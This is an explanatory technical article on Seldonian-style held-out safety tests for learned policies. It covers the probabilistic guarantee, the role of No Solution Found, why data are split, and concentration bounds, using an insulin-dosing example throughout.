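# Held-out safety tests: certifying that a learned policy meets a constraint on unseen data

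## What a safety certificate promises

A held-out safety test is a statistical check that a machine-learning algorithm runs on its own output before releasing it. The algorithm uses one part of its data to choose a policy, meaning a trained model or a rule for choosing actions. It then uses the rest, which played no role in that choice, to check whether the policy keeps some undesirable behaviour within a stated limit. A policy that passes receives a certificate, which consists of the passed test, the risk of error that the user accepted in advance, and the assumptions behind the calculation. The method grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the consequences of its actions, and researchers have since applied it to prediction, classification and, in 2025, language models.

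### The guarantee

The calculator in an insulin pump recommends a dose before each meal for a person with type 1 diabetes. Too large a dose can push blood sugar dangerously low (hypoglycaemia). Suppose a manufacturer wants to learn a better dosing rule from records of several hundred days. The population is every day on which the rule might run, whatever the patient's meals and metabolism, and the recorded days are a sample from it. The statistics assume independent draws, meaning that the outcome of one recorded day doesn't change the probabilities for the next, though consecutive days from one real patient may not satisfy this. The manufacturer can calculate the mean over the sample, but the mean over the population is a fixed, unknown number.

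A safety constraint applies to the population mean. If the limit is hypoglycaemia on 1% of days, a rule with a true rate of 1.5% violates it, but 100 independent days under that rule will contain no episodes about 22% of the time. A record of 100 days without an episode is therefore weak evidence that a rule meets the limit.

Some notation makes the promise exact. Write D for the data, a for the algorithm and θ for the policy it returns, so that θ = a(D). The constraint function g(θ) is a number that measures undesirable behaviour on the whole population, and by convention a policy is acceptable when g(θ) ≤ 0. In 2019 Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, required of an algorithm that

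Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The user picks δ (delta), the largest acceptable probability of returning a policy that breaks the constraint. The only random quantity in the formula is D, the batch of records. The population, g and δ are fixed, but a different batch could lead the same algorithm to a different policy, so the probability is taken over the possible batches. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the same work, allows D to include any random numbers that the algorithm uses internally. If a thousand manufacturers each ran the algorithm at δ = 0.05 on their own independent records from the same population, on average at most 50 of them would end up with a policy that breaks the constraint.

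δ is easily confused with the limit inside g. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), in a review of this approach, gives "the probability of causing harm should be at most 5%" as an example of a constraint a user might specify. If that 5% caps how often the released policy does harm, it belongs in g, and the user still has to choose δ. Raising the cap gives a weaker claim that is still certified, while raising δ weakens the evidence for the claim. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), which certifies selections of recorded experience for reinforcement learning, reports a rerun of its test on nine tasks at δ = 0.5 (even odds). One unsafe result became safe and one safe result became unsafe. The mean cost, a score for unsafe behaviour, rose on five of the nine tasks, including from 3.4 to 43.8 on the task that became unsafe.

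A user with several constraints sets a separate δ for each, and each constraint then holds with its own probability. With two constraints at δ = 0.05, at least one could fail in as many as 10% of runs. A user who needs both to hold together can combine them into a single g that equals 0 when both are satisfied and 1 otherwise.

The guarantee is also stricter than a bound on average harm. Other methods bound the expected harm across data sets, so two runs with no harm can offset one with a 3% rate. *Conformal Policy Control* notes that such bounds are tighter on average but permit occasional violations, while high-probability bounds are more conservative.

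### When the algorithm returns nothing

When the data cannot support releasing any policy, the algorithm outputs No Solution Found (NSF). According to UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a plain-language overview of the research, this can happen because the user asked for something impossible (several common definitions of fairness, for instance, cannot all hold at once) or asked for a very high probability but supplied very little data. The algorithm also returns NSF when it chooses a candidate that looks good on the first part of the data but fails on the second. The output does not distinguish these cases. NSF can be rare when there is plenty of data. In an experiment on 43,303 student records, the constraint was that average errors in predicted grades should differ between men and women by no more than 0.05 grade points, and at δ = 0.05 the algorithms never returned NSF.

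The formula needs a value of g for every possible output, including "no solution found" (NSF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) sets g(NSF) = 0, which makes NSF acceptable by definition, so an algorithm can always satisfy the guarantee by returning it. If NSF counted as a violation, an algorithm with ten days of records would have no way to satisfy the guarantee, since every output open to it might be a violation.

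Because the convention sets g(NSF) = 0, an algorithm that always returns NSF satisfies the guarantee at any δ. The guarantee therefore limits harm but does not measure usefulness, which a user has to judge separately by how often the algorithm returns a policy and how good those policies are. The convention also assumes a fallback exists, such as a manufacturer's present dosing rule or a developer's base model, but it does not certify that fallback. If the present dosing rule causes hypoglycaemia on 3% of days, a patient who stays on it still faces that risk. Thomas and colleagues concede in the 2017 preprint that the formulation may not be viable where some decision other than NSF has to be made.

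### Two kinds of constraint

The simplest constraint caps the rate of harmful outcomes. Score each day 1 if it contains an episode of hypoglycaemia and 0 if it does not. The population mean of these scores is the rate of bad days, and a cap of 1% becomes

g(θ) = rate(θ) − 0.01.

Chittepu and colleagues use the same form for language models, replacing the rate with the expected harmfulness of a model's responses and 0.01 with a tolerance τ.

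Often nobody can say what rate is tolerable, but everybody agrees that a new policy should not be worse than the old one. With θ₀ for the policy now in use, the constraint becomes

g(θ) = rate(θ) − rate(θ₀).

Thomas and colleagues (2019) applied this kind of constraint to insulin dosing in a detailed simulator of human metabolism. They scored each simulated day by how much low blood sugar it contained, with especially heavy penalties for hypoglycaemia, and required that a new policy not raise the expected score. Over 200 trials, their algorithm never returned a policy that raised it, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. A similar algorithm without the constraint often returned policies that increased low blood sugar, even though its reward function penalised hypoglycaemia. To state the constraint, a doctor needs only to recognise a bad day in a record,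 not to know which calculator settings cause bad days. However, the constraint is relative to the old policy, so if that policy is poor, an equally poor replacement satisfies it.

### Origin and name

The idea took its present form in Thomas's doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015). He called an algorithm safe if it was unlikely to return a policy that performed worse than a baseline set by the user, and he allowed it to return No Solution Found. The 2017 preprint by Thomas and colleagues extended the definition from poor performance to any behaviour the user regards as undesirable. It also introduced the name "Seldonian", after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The *Science* paper of November 2019 brought the framework to a wide readership. In this framework, the designer first writes down the algorithm's goal, which is to maximise an objective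 subject to one or more constraints of the form above. The designer then creates an interface through which users can supply their own g, and finally the algorithm itself. An algorithm is Seldonian if it meets the probabilistic constraints, however well it does on the objective. It is quasi-Seldonian if the guarantee rests on an approximation, such as treating a sample mean as normally distributed. The framework moves the burden of avoiding bad behaviour from the user, who may be a doctor or an admissions officer, to the designer.

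### Readings that the guarantee does not support

A certificate limits the average rate of harm, so individual outcomes can still be harmful. A dosing rule that causes 1,000 episodes of hypoglycaemia in 100,000 days meets the 1% cap. The average can also hide a much higher rate in one group. Suppose the rule causes an episode on 40% of days for a group of patients who account for 2% of all days, and on 0.2% of days for everyone else. The overall rate is 0.996%, so the constraint holds. Protecting that group requires a separate constraint for it.

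The probability 1 − δ applies to the procedure before the data are collected, not to the particular policy it returns. Once the algorithm has run, θ is fixed, and g(θ) is either at most zero or not. Thomas reports that people confused the two when he presented his work. He gives the example of a researcher whose executive asks for a 95% confidence lower bound on a new policy's performance. If the researcher calculates 0.8, the correct report is that 0.8 is a 95% confidence lower bound. This describes how often the method produces a correct bound, so it would be wrong to say that the policy will perform at 0.8 or better with probability 0.95. Bayes' rule could give a probability that this particular policy is safe, but it would need a prior belief about how likely candidates are to be safe, which the guarantee does not use.

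The most consequential mistake is to read δ as the share of released policies that are bad. Suppose the algorithm's search for good performance tends to push candidates over the edge, so that 90% of the policies it puts to the test sit just beyond the limit, and the test lets 5% of these through. The other 10% of candidates are safe, but the held-out data are few and only 10% of the safe ones manage to pass. Over 10,000 runs:

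| Candidate policy | Runs | Chance of passing | Policies returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just beyond the limit | 9,000 | 5% | 450 |
| Within the limit | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| All | 10,000 | 5.5% | 550 |

In 10,000 runs, the algorithm returns 550 policies and ends in NSF the other 9,450 times. Of the returned policies, 450 break the constraint. That is 4.5% of all runs, which is within δ = 5%, but a regulator who sees only the returned policies would find that about 82% of them break the constraint.

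That share depends on quantities the guarantee doesn't fix. If half the candidates were safe and the test passed 80% of those, with everything else as before, the error rate would be 2.5% and about 6% of the returned policies would be bad. In general, the share cannot exceed δ divided by the probability that the algorithm returns a policy. At δ = 0.05, the share is at most 6.25% for an algorithm that returns a policy in 80% of runs, but could be as high as 91% for one that does so in 5.5% of runs. A high rate of NSF is therefore a reason to trust a certificate less when one is issued. These shares don't measure how far the bad policies exceed the limit. In the example they are only just over it, and a sound test passes policies far over the limit much less often than 5% of the time.

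Thomas gives the extreme example of an algorithm that returns No Solution Found (NSF) with probability 1 − δ regardless of the data and otherwise returns some policy. The algorithm is safe by his definition, but if the user sets a baseline that no policy can reach, every policy it returns is bad. He writes that the correct claim is that, with confidence 1 − δ, a safe algorithm will return either NSF or a good policy. If an algorithm never returns a policy, the share of returned policies that are bad is undefined. *Certified Safety Curation*, which checked its certificates on 500 fresh draws of data per task, therefore prints dashes for the tasks that never certify.

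Conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, offers a stronger guarantee. As long as the current policy is far enough from the best one, then with high probability the policy will change and the change will be an improvement. But Thomas found that the method needed an impractical amount of data to keep that guarantee. In his small grid-navigation problem, it needed more recorded episodes to make a single improvement than his own methods needed to come close to the best policy. He adds that Kakade and Langford never meant it to be used this way.

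## Why the safety data are kept apart from the candidate data

Splitting the data in two is the usual way to meet the guarantee. *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, notes that other designs are possible, but this one is the simplest and the rest of the theory builds on it.

### The algorithm step by step

1. Partition the data into a candidate set and a safety set with no record in common. A manufacturer with 1,000 recorded days of insulin dosing might put 400 in the candidate set and 600 in the safety set.
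2. Search the candidate set for a single policy that scores well on the objective and looks likely to pass the coming test. This is the candidate policy.
3. Score the candidate policy on every record in the safety set, and turn the scores into a high-confidence upper bound on g, which is a number that is at least the true g with probability 1 − δ. (If the records come from an older policy, the algorithm first has to reweight them.)
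4. If the bound is at most zero, return the candidate policy. Otherwise return No Solution Found (NSF).

Chittepu and colleagues kept the same steps for language models in 2025.

Seldonian ML's *Tutorial C*, part of the documentation for an open-source toolkit, runs the whole procedure on a made-up problem. The task is to predict a number Y from a number X with a straight line, where Y equals X plus random noise. The user requires the line's mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and truth) to be at most 2.0 and at least 1.25, with δ = 0.1 for each constraint. The contrived lower limit conflicts with the objective of making the error small and rules out the best possible line, whose error is about 1.0.

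The program chose a line on 400 of 1,000 points and measured an error of about 1.61 on the other 600. The upper bound on "error minus 2.0" was −0.27 and the upper bound on "1.25 minus error" was −0.24, so the error should lie between about 1.49 and 1.73. Both bounds are below zero, so the program returned the line. The line's true error, calculated from the known formula that generated the data, is about 1.71, which satisfies both constraints and is just below the top of that range.

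### What goes wrong without the split

Using the same records to choose a policy and to test its safety can make the test unreliable. The algorithm would compute a bound for each possible policy on all the data, discard the policies whose bound exceeds zero, and return the best of the rest. Each bound is sound on its own, but searching many policies for any that passes gives the algorithm more chances to find an unsafe one that passes by luck.

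Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, illustrate the problem with an example of two policies that both break the constraint. The test wrongly passes each one with probability up to δ, and the algorithm errs if either passes, so its error rate can be as large as 2δ. This is the multiple comparisons problem, and it grows quickly with the number of policies. Suppose 100 policies all lie just beyond the limit, each passes with probability 5%, and the tests are independent. The chance that none passes is 0.95 to the power 100, or 0.6%, so the algorithm returns a bad policy 99.4% of the time. With only 14 such policies, it returns a bad one more than half the time.

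Tests on the same records are seldom independent, and the correlation between them changes these figures. If two bad policies tested at δ = 5% recommend almost the same doses, they pass or fail together, and the chance that at least one passes stays near 5%. If the tests are independent, the chance is 9.75%. It can reach 10% if the two policies never pass together, because the probabilities then add. Suppose one dosing rule causes hypoglycaemia on days with exercise and the other on days without. A sample with too few exercise days makes the first rule look safer than it is and the second look more dangerous, so the two errors don't happen together.

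The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. This is the union bound, and it holds however the events are correlated. If each of k policies is tested with an error rate of δ, the probability of at least one error is therefore at most kδ. The bound is uninformative once kδ reaches 1, and with 100 policies at δ = 5% it is 5. Thomas and colleagues give the general form in the supplement to their 2019 paper. An algorithm that returns the best policy among those it classifies as safe can err with probability as large as δ times the number of policies it could choose from, up to a maximum of 1. A dosing rule with two settings that can each take 100 values allows 10,000 policies.

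Positive correlation makes the real error rate lower than the cap, but the difference can't be calculated without knowing the population. A search procedure also tends to find policies that do better on the sample than they would on new data. If a manufacturer had 100 rules with a 1.5% rate of bad days, each with its own 100 days of records, about 22 would have no bad days on record, and the algorithm would choose one of those. On 600 new days, the chosen rule would cause about nine bad days.

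The search can still overfit in this way when the data are split, but a policy that merely fits the quirks of the candidate set has no such advantage on the safety set, where it usually fails and the algorithm returns NSF. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues found that when they had few records, the simplest version of their search tended to find policies that looked as though they would pass easily but then failed the test. Splitting also leaves less data for both the search and the test. The share kept for the test varies. The 2015 algorithm kept four-fifths of the records, while the UMass tutorials keep 60%.

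### The proof

Let θ be the candidate policy and U the upper bound the algorithm computes for it on the safety set. We want to show that, whatever the candidate set contains, the probability that the algorithm returns a policy with g(θ) > 0 is at most δ. The argument has four premises, and careless practice can violate each of them.

Given the candidate set, the candidate policy θ is fixed. The search may use random numbers, but they count as part of the candidate set, and nothing in the safety set affects the result. The test can therefore treat θ as a policy chosen before the safety records existed. A researcher who looks at the safety set breaks this premise. Suppose the algorithm returns NSF. She reads through the safety records, notices that most episodes followed exercise, lowers the dose after exercise and runs the test again on the same days. The new policy depends on the safety set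 through her, even though the code keeps them separate. For this reason, UMass' *Advanced Topics* states that a run after an NSF must use entirely new data in the safety test. The dependence can also be less direct. In one version of an incremental algorithm that Thomas and colleagues described in 2015, the result of a test affects which policy collects the next batch of records. That batch helps to choose the next candidate policy, and the old safety records then help to test it.

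Once θ is fixed, each record in the safety set gives an unbiased score, meaning that the score's average over the population is g(θ). For a 1% cap on bad days, the score is 0.99 on a day with an episode and −0.01 on a day without. The scores are independent because the records are independent and θ was chosen without them. If the algorithm had chosen θ using the same records, each score would depend on all of them through θ. The scores would also tend to be too low, because the search favours policies that do well on those particular days.

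Duplicate or related records can make the safety data depend on the candidate data even after a formal split. If a logging fault stores each day twice and the copies fall on opposite sides of the partition, the algorithm tests θ on days it already used to choose θ. Related records are harder to spot. A rule tuned on some days from 20 patients will look good on other days from the same patients, but this is poor evidence about new patients. If the rule is meant for new patients, the manufacturer has to split by patient and count each patient as one observation. If 300 days appear twice each within the safety set, the calculation treats them as 600 independent observations and makes the safety margin about 29% too narrow, which turns a 5% error rate into about 12% when the sample mean is roughly normal.

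The algorithm returns θ only when U ≤ 0, and θ is bad only when g(θ) > 0, so it can return a bad policy only if the bound U falls below the true value g(θ). This no longer holds if the manufacturer changes the threshold after seeing the result. Suppose a policy's true rate of bad days is 1.2%, the limit is 1%, and the safety set gives an upper bound of 1.3%. The algorithm should return NSF. If the manufacturer then raises the limit to 1.3%, the policy passes and reaches patients, even though it breaks the original limit and the bound was correct.

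The manufacturer can still claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1.3%. But δ no longer limits how often the manufacturer releases a rule with a rate above 1%. A manufacturer who always raised the limit to match the bound would never get NSF and would release every bad candidate. Redefining an episode after seeing the scores does more harm, because the manufacturer is then choosing, from several versions of g, the one that the sample happens to favour, and the multiple comparisons problem returns.

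For a fixed policy, a high-confidence upper bound falls below the true value with probability at most δ. A method that exceeds its stated error rate doesn't meet this definition. The UMass tutorials use a bound based on Student's t statistic, which estimates uncertainty from the spread of the sample. A sample of 100 days without an episode has no spread, so the bound on the rate is exactly zero and the rule passes a 1% limit. A rule with a true rate of 1.5% produces such a sample, and so passes the test, 22% of the time, even though the test's nominal error rate is 5%.

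If all four premises hold, the rest is short. When the candidate policy meets the constraint, the algorithm cannot return a bad policy, because its only possible outputs are that policy and NSF. When the candidate policy breaks the constraint, the algorithm returns it with probability at most δ. Both statements are true for every possible candidate set, so averaging over candidate sets gives

Pr(a bad policy is returned) ≤ δ × Pr(the candidate policy is bad) ≤ δ.

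The example in the previous section, where 90% of candidates were just beyond the limit, had an error rate of 4.5% for this reason.

The proof doesn't depend on how the search works or who ran it, so the safety test can certify a model trained by a third party if the safety records played no part in its training. A buyer may find that condition hard to check. The test can only accept or refuse the model and cannot adjust it. In that sense, *Conformal Policy Control* is right to object that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate an existing one that a third party's algorithm trained.

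### Several constraints at once

With several constraints, the algorithm tests each one separately. The code in UMass' *Safety Test* computes a bound for each constraint in turn, using the same safety set and that constraint's own δᵢ, and fails the policy as soon as one bound exceeds zero. Testing several constraints needs no correction of the kind used when testing many policies, because a policy has to pass every constraint's test, whereas a search over policies can return an unsafe one after a single lucky pass.

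To see why, fix the candidate set, and with it θ. Which constraints θ breaks is then a fact about θ and the population that the safety set cannot change. If θ breaks none of them, no error is possible. Otherwise, take any constraint that it breaks and call it number j. The algorithm returns θ only if all the bounds are at most zero, so in particular Uⱼ ≤ 0 < gⱼ(θ). The bound for constraint j has then fallen below the true value, which happens with probability at most δⱼ. Therefore

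Pr(the returned policy breaks any constraint) ≤ δⱼ ≤ the largest δᵢ.

As before, this is true for every candidate set, so it also holds on average over candidate sets. The number of tests and the correlation between them don't matter. With ten constraints at δ = 0.05, the algorithm returns a policy that breaks at least one of them in at most 5% of runs. A policy that breaks two constraints is returned only if both bounds fail.

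This is stronger than the general guarantee, which limits each constraint separately. With two constraints at δ = 0.05, an algorithm could satisfy the general guarantee and still break one constraint in 5% of runs and the other in a different 5%, for a total of 10%. The split algorithm returns a policy that breaks either constraint in at most 5% of runs, because each run tests only one candidate, and a candidate that breaks either constraint passes the test at most 5% of the time.

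Extra constraints make it harder for good policies to pass. If a good policy has an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it passes all of them 64% of the time when there are two tests and about 11% of the time when there are ten.

The 2019 experiments on student grades were stricter than this argument requires. Thomas and colleagues limited the gap d between the average prediction errors for men and for women to at most ε in either direction. They split this into two constraints, d ≤ ε and d ≥ −ε, and gave each one δ/2 because both had to hold. But a model can break only one of them at a time and has to pass both tests, so giving each the full δ would still have kept the chance of accepting a model that breaks the constraint within δ. Halving δ is safe, but with Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that works for any score with a known range, it makes the margin about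 11% wider at δ = 0.05, and making up for that takes about 23% more data.

### Constraints built from several estimates

Some constraints combine several unknown quantities in one expression. UMass works through the example

g(θ) = |MSE_male − MSE_female| − 1,

which requires that a model's mean squared errors for men and for women differ by at most 1. Stephen Giguere, one of the 2019 paper's coauthors, proposed an interface in which the user types such an expression from a menu of ready-made quantities, called base variables. The software computes a confidence interval for each base variable and carries the intervals through the expression one operation at a time.

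Suppose the safety set gives an interval of 2.1 to 2.7 for MSE_male and 1.8 to 2.4 for MSE_female. The calculation then runs as follows:

| Operation | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| MSE_male − MSE_female | 2.1 − 2.4 = −0.3 | 2.7 − 1.8 = 0.9 |
| Absolute value | 0 | 0.9 |
| Subtract 1 | −1 | −0.1 |

The software subtracts the smallest value for women from the largest value for men to get the upper end of the difference, and the largest value for women from the smallest value for men to get the lower end. The difference ranges from −0.3 to 0.9, so its absolute value ranges from 0 to 0.9. After the final step, the upper end is −0.1, which is the high-confidence upper bound on g. The model passes because this bound is below zero.

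Here the user does have to share δ among the intervals, because the bound is only certain to be correct if both intervals contain their true values. Suppose the true errors are 3.0 for men and 1.9 for women. The difference of 1.1 breaks the constraint, but the model can still pass if the interval for men is too low, even when the interval for women is correct. A miss in the interval for women could do the same, so the two error probabilities add up. If each interval had 95% confidence, the chance of at least one miss could reach 10%. To keep the total at δ = 0.05, the software can give each interval 97.5% confidence. With more base variables, each gets a smaller share of δ and a wider interval. A constraint built from four error rates would leave each one δ/4.

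An even division is simple but can make the intervals wider than necessary. In this example, the true difference has only one sign. If men have the larger error, a bad model can pass only when the upper end of the interval for men is too low or the lower end for women is too high, so only two of the four ends matter. Ordinary 95% intervals, with a 2.5% chance of a miss at each end, would then be enough. A general-purpose program avoids this case-by-case analysis by requiring all the intervals to hold at once.

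Sometimes the user can avoid intervals within intervals. In their regression algorithms, Thomas and colleagues paired each man with a woman and took the difference between the two prediction errors as a single observation. This gives one list of scores with one mean, so δ does not have to be split among base variables. But pairing discards records when the groups differ in size. With 600 men and 400 women, 200 of the men go unused.

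Pairing doesn't work for a ratio, such as one group's approval rate divided by another's, because a ratio of two sample averages is a biased estimate of the true ratio. Interval propagation can give an upper limit by dividing the upper end of the numerator's interval by the lower end of the denominator's. If the denominator's interval includes zero, the ratio has no finite upper limit and the model cannot pass.

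*Seldonian Toolkit*, by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, describes software that lets a user assemble such expressions from building blocks on a screen. Its example requires that the rates of positive decisions for men and women differ by at most 0.15, and it gives 0.001 as a value a user might choose for δ. The bound for each subtraction assumes that both estimates are off in the most damaging direction at the same time, which is unlikely when they come from separate groups of people. The resulting bound on g is usually wider than necessary, so the algorithm needs more data to pass a model and returns NSF for some models that a sharper calculation would pass.

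## Bounds that hold for any bounded distribution

The safety test needs an upper bound that rarely falls below the true value of g. Concentration inequalities supply such bounds by limiting how often a sample's mean lands far from the population mean. The inequalities below hold at any sample size and for any distribution of scores within a known range, so the user doesn't have to assume that the scores are normally distributed.

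Most of this section uses one example. A manufacturer tests a candidate dosing rule on 1,000 held-out days, and on 30 of them (3%) the patient has a mild episode of low blood sugar, which counts as a harmful outcome. The limit on harmful outcomes is 5% of days, and δ is 5%. The test must determine whether the true rate could still be above 5%.

### Hoeffding's inequality

Wassily Hoeffding published the best-known concentration inequality in 1963. For n independent scores between a and b, with sample mean X̄ and population mean μ, it gives

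Pr(μ − X̄ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt² / (b − a)²).

The left side is the probability that the sample looks safer than the population by t or more. To turn this into an upper bound, set the right side equal to δ and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ,

μ ≤ X̄ + (b − a) √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

In the example, each day scores 0 or 1, so b − a = 1. Since ln(1/0.05) is about 3.00, the margin is √(3.00/2,000), or 3.87 percentage points. The upper bound is 6.87%, which is above the limit, so the algorithm returns NSF.

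The margin in Hoeffding's bound depends only on the range, the number of records and δ, so it has to be wide enough for the most variable scores possible, with half at each end of the range. On a scale from 0 to 1, those scores have a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 0.5, whereas yes/no scores with a 3% rate have one of about 0.17. The bound is therefore needlessly cautious for rare harms.

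### The empirical Bernstein bound

An inequality that George Bennett published in 1962 takes the spread of the scores into account. For scores between 0 and 1, its margin is

√(2V ln(1/δ) / n) + ln(1/δ) / 3n,

where V is the population variance, the square of the standard deviation. The user doesn't know V. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replaced it with the sample variance Vₙ and proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

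μ ≤ X̄ + √(2Vₙ ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / 3(n − 1).

The changes allow for the possibility that the sample understates the spread. Maurer and Pontil assign half of δ to that error and half to the error in the mean, which is why 2/δ replaces 1/δ. They show that the population's standard deviation exceeds the sample's by more than √(2 ln(2/δ) / (n − 1)) with probability at most δ/2. Putting this allowance into Bennett's formula adds about 2 ln(2/δ) / (n − 1) to the margin, which combines with Bennett's last term, ln(2/δ) / (3n), to give the factor of 7/3.

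In the example, Vₙ is 0.0291 and ln 40 is 3.69. The square-root term is 1.47 percentage points and the last term is 0.86, so the upper bound is 5.33% and the rule narrowly fails.

The last term doesn't depend on the scores. It shrinks as 1/n, faster than the square-root term, but it dominates in small samples. With ten records it is 0.96, so the bound is useless for scores between 0 and 1. The formula is also looser than Hoeffding's when the scores are spread out. For 500 harmful outcomes in 1,000, it gives a bound of 55.2%, while Hoeffding's gives 53.9%.

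### The exact binomial bound

When every score is yes or no, the manufacturer can do without a general inequality. The number of harmful outcomes among n independent days follows the binomial distribution, which depends on only one unknown, the true rate p. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson used this in 1934. Their upper bound after k harmful outcomes is the rate p at which a sample with k or fewer would turn up with probability exactly δ:

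Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i days out of n. At any higher rate, a sample this good would be rarer than δ. Software finds the answer as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. For 30 in 1,000 that gives 4.05%, and the rule passes.

With no harmful outcomes, the bound simplifies to 1 − δ^(1/n). After 100 days without a harmful outcome, it is 2.95%, whereas the t bound in the earlier example was zero.

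| Bound | Upper bound for 30 in 1,000 | Result at a 5% limit | Most harmful outcomes that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 6.87% | NSF | 11 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 5.33% | NSF | 27 |
| Exact binomial | 4.05% | Pass | 38 |

All three bounds are valid, but some are more conservative than others. If the true rate were 5%, a sample would have 30 or fewer harmful outcomes about 0.1% of the time, so there is strong evidence that this rule's true rate is below 5%. A rule with a true rate of 3% passes the exact binomial test in about 94% of samples, the empirical Bernstein test in about a third, and Hoeffding's test in fewer than one in 10,000.

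The manufacturer has to choose the bound before looking at the safety set, because computing several bounds and keeping the lowest brings back the multiple comparisons problem. Student's t gives an even lower figure, 3.9%, for the same data, but its error rate isn't guaranteed.

### Why the range has to be known

Yes/no scores are bounded by construction, but costs may not be. Suppose the manufacturer wants the mean cost of treating low blood sugar to stay below $5 a day, and all 1,000 days in the safety set cost nothing. If the rule causes an injury that costs $10 million on one day in 100,000, the mean cost is $100 a day, 20 times the limit. Yet 99% of samples of 1,000 days contain no such injury, and no calculation on 1,000 zeros can distinguish this rule from a harmless one.

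Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved in 1956 that this problem has no general solution. If a test of a one-sided claim about a mean has at most a δ chance of rejecting the claim when it is true, for every distribution with a finite mean, then it also has at most a δ chance of rejecting the claim when it is false (as stated in Zhu and Duchi, 2026, *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*). A safety test tries to reject the claim that a policy is unsafe, so at δ = 5% such a test would pass a good policy at most 5% of the time, and the manufacturer could do as well by ignoring the data and releasing one policy in 20 at random.

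Suppose the test passes a harmless rule with probability π. A second rule could behave identically except that, with a tiny probability ε per day, it causes a loss so large that the mean breaks the limit. A large enough loss will do this however small ε is. With probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, none of the n records from the second rule contains the large loss, so the test passes that rule with probability at least π(1 − ε)ⁿ. Because the second rule breaks the limit, this must be at most δ, so π can't exceed δ / (1 − ε)ⁿ. With δ at 5%, ε at one in 100,000 and 1,000 records, the cap is 5.05%, and it falls to 5% as ε shrinks towards zero.

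A known maximum rules out arbitrarily large losses, but if that maximum is large, a useful bound can still require many samples. If no day can cost more than $10,000, then 1,000 days at zero cost give an upper bound of $387 a day from Hoeffding and $86 from empirical Bernstein. No valid bound can go below about $29.90 for this sample, because a rule that costs $10,000 on 0.299% of days has that mean and still produces 1,000 zero-cost days 5% of the time. The manufacturer therefore cannot certify the $5 limit from this sample with any valid formula.

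The maximum has to come from the definition of the score, not from the largest cost in the sample, because the sample may have missed a larger one. A manufacturer can define the score so that any cost above $10,000 counts as $10,000, but the certificate then covers only the capped cost. Records from an older policy cause a similar problem, because reweighting them can greatly widen the range.

An upper bound on mean harm requires a known maximum for harm, but no known minimum. Days that turn out far better than expected can lower the sample mean, but the maximum still limits how bad a rare, unseen disaster can be. In *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021) prove their upper bound using only the maximum, and the older method they refine also requires only that.

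### Anderson's bound and its refinement

T. W. Anderson's 1969 bound uses all the scores instead of summarising them by their mean and spread. It starts from a curve showing, for each value, the share of the sample at or below it. With probability 1 − δ, the same curve for the population is never more than β below the sample's curve. For 1,000 records and δ = 5%, β is about 0.0385. Anderson's upper bound is the mean of the worst population that meets this condition, which is the sample with the lowest β share of its scores moved to the top of the range.

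In the example, this moves 3.85% of the days from 0 to 1 and gives about 6.9%, almost the same as Hoeffding's bound. Anderson's bound is tighter than Hoeffding's when scores are graded. If every day scored 0.5, the same share would move only from 0.5 to 1, and the margin would be half of Hoeffding's. Phan and colleagues report that Anderson's bound is never looser than Hoeffding's for δ up to 50%. They also find it usually much tighter than empirical Bernstein, except when the variance is tiny compared with the range and the sample is large. The example, with 30 harmful outcomes in 1,000, is one of these exceptions.

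Anderson's band has to hold along the whole curve at once, although the test needs only the mean. Phan and colleagues recover some of that waste by simulation:

1. Choose a rule that ranks possible samples from safest-looking to most dangerous-looking. Anderson's own bound can serve as the ranking.
2. Draw n random numbers between 0 and 1 and sort them. They stand in for the unknown heights of the population's curve at the n scores.
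3. Find the largest mean those heights allow for any sample that ranks as safe as the observed one or safer.
4. Repeat many times and take the 1 − δ quantile of the results.

They prove that this bound is valid, and that with Anderson's ranking it never exceeds Anderson's bound. For yes/no data, with the sample mean as the ranking, it equals the exact binomial bound. They drew 10,000 samples at each of several sizes from three distributions, and the new bound was lower on average than Hoeffding's and empirical Bernstein's for all three. It was also lower than Anderson's when most scores were low and a few were high, the usual pattern for rare harms, but about the same when most scores were high.

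### Bounds from betting

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, derive bounds from an imaginary game. To test whether the true rate of harmful days could be 5% or more, picture a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each day in turn that it will be clean. A day with score X multiplies her wealth by

1 + ℓ(m − X),

where m is the rate under test, here 0.05, and ℓ sets the size of the bet. She has to choose ℓ before she sees the day's score, and ℓ has to be small enough that she can never go into debt. With ℓ = 0.4, a clean day multiplies her wealth by 1.02 and a harmful one by 0.62.

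If the true rate is 5% or more, every bet is fair or unfavorable to her, and her expected wealth never rises above $1. A quantity that can't be negative and averages at most $1 reaches $20 at most one time in 20 (Markov's inequality). If she reaches $20, which is $1/δ, the manufacturer can therefore reject every rate of 5% or more. After 970 clean days and 30 harmful ones she has about $130, and the dosing rule passes. The upper bound is the largest rate m at which she does not reach $20.

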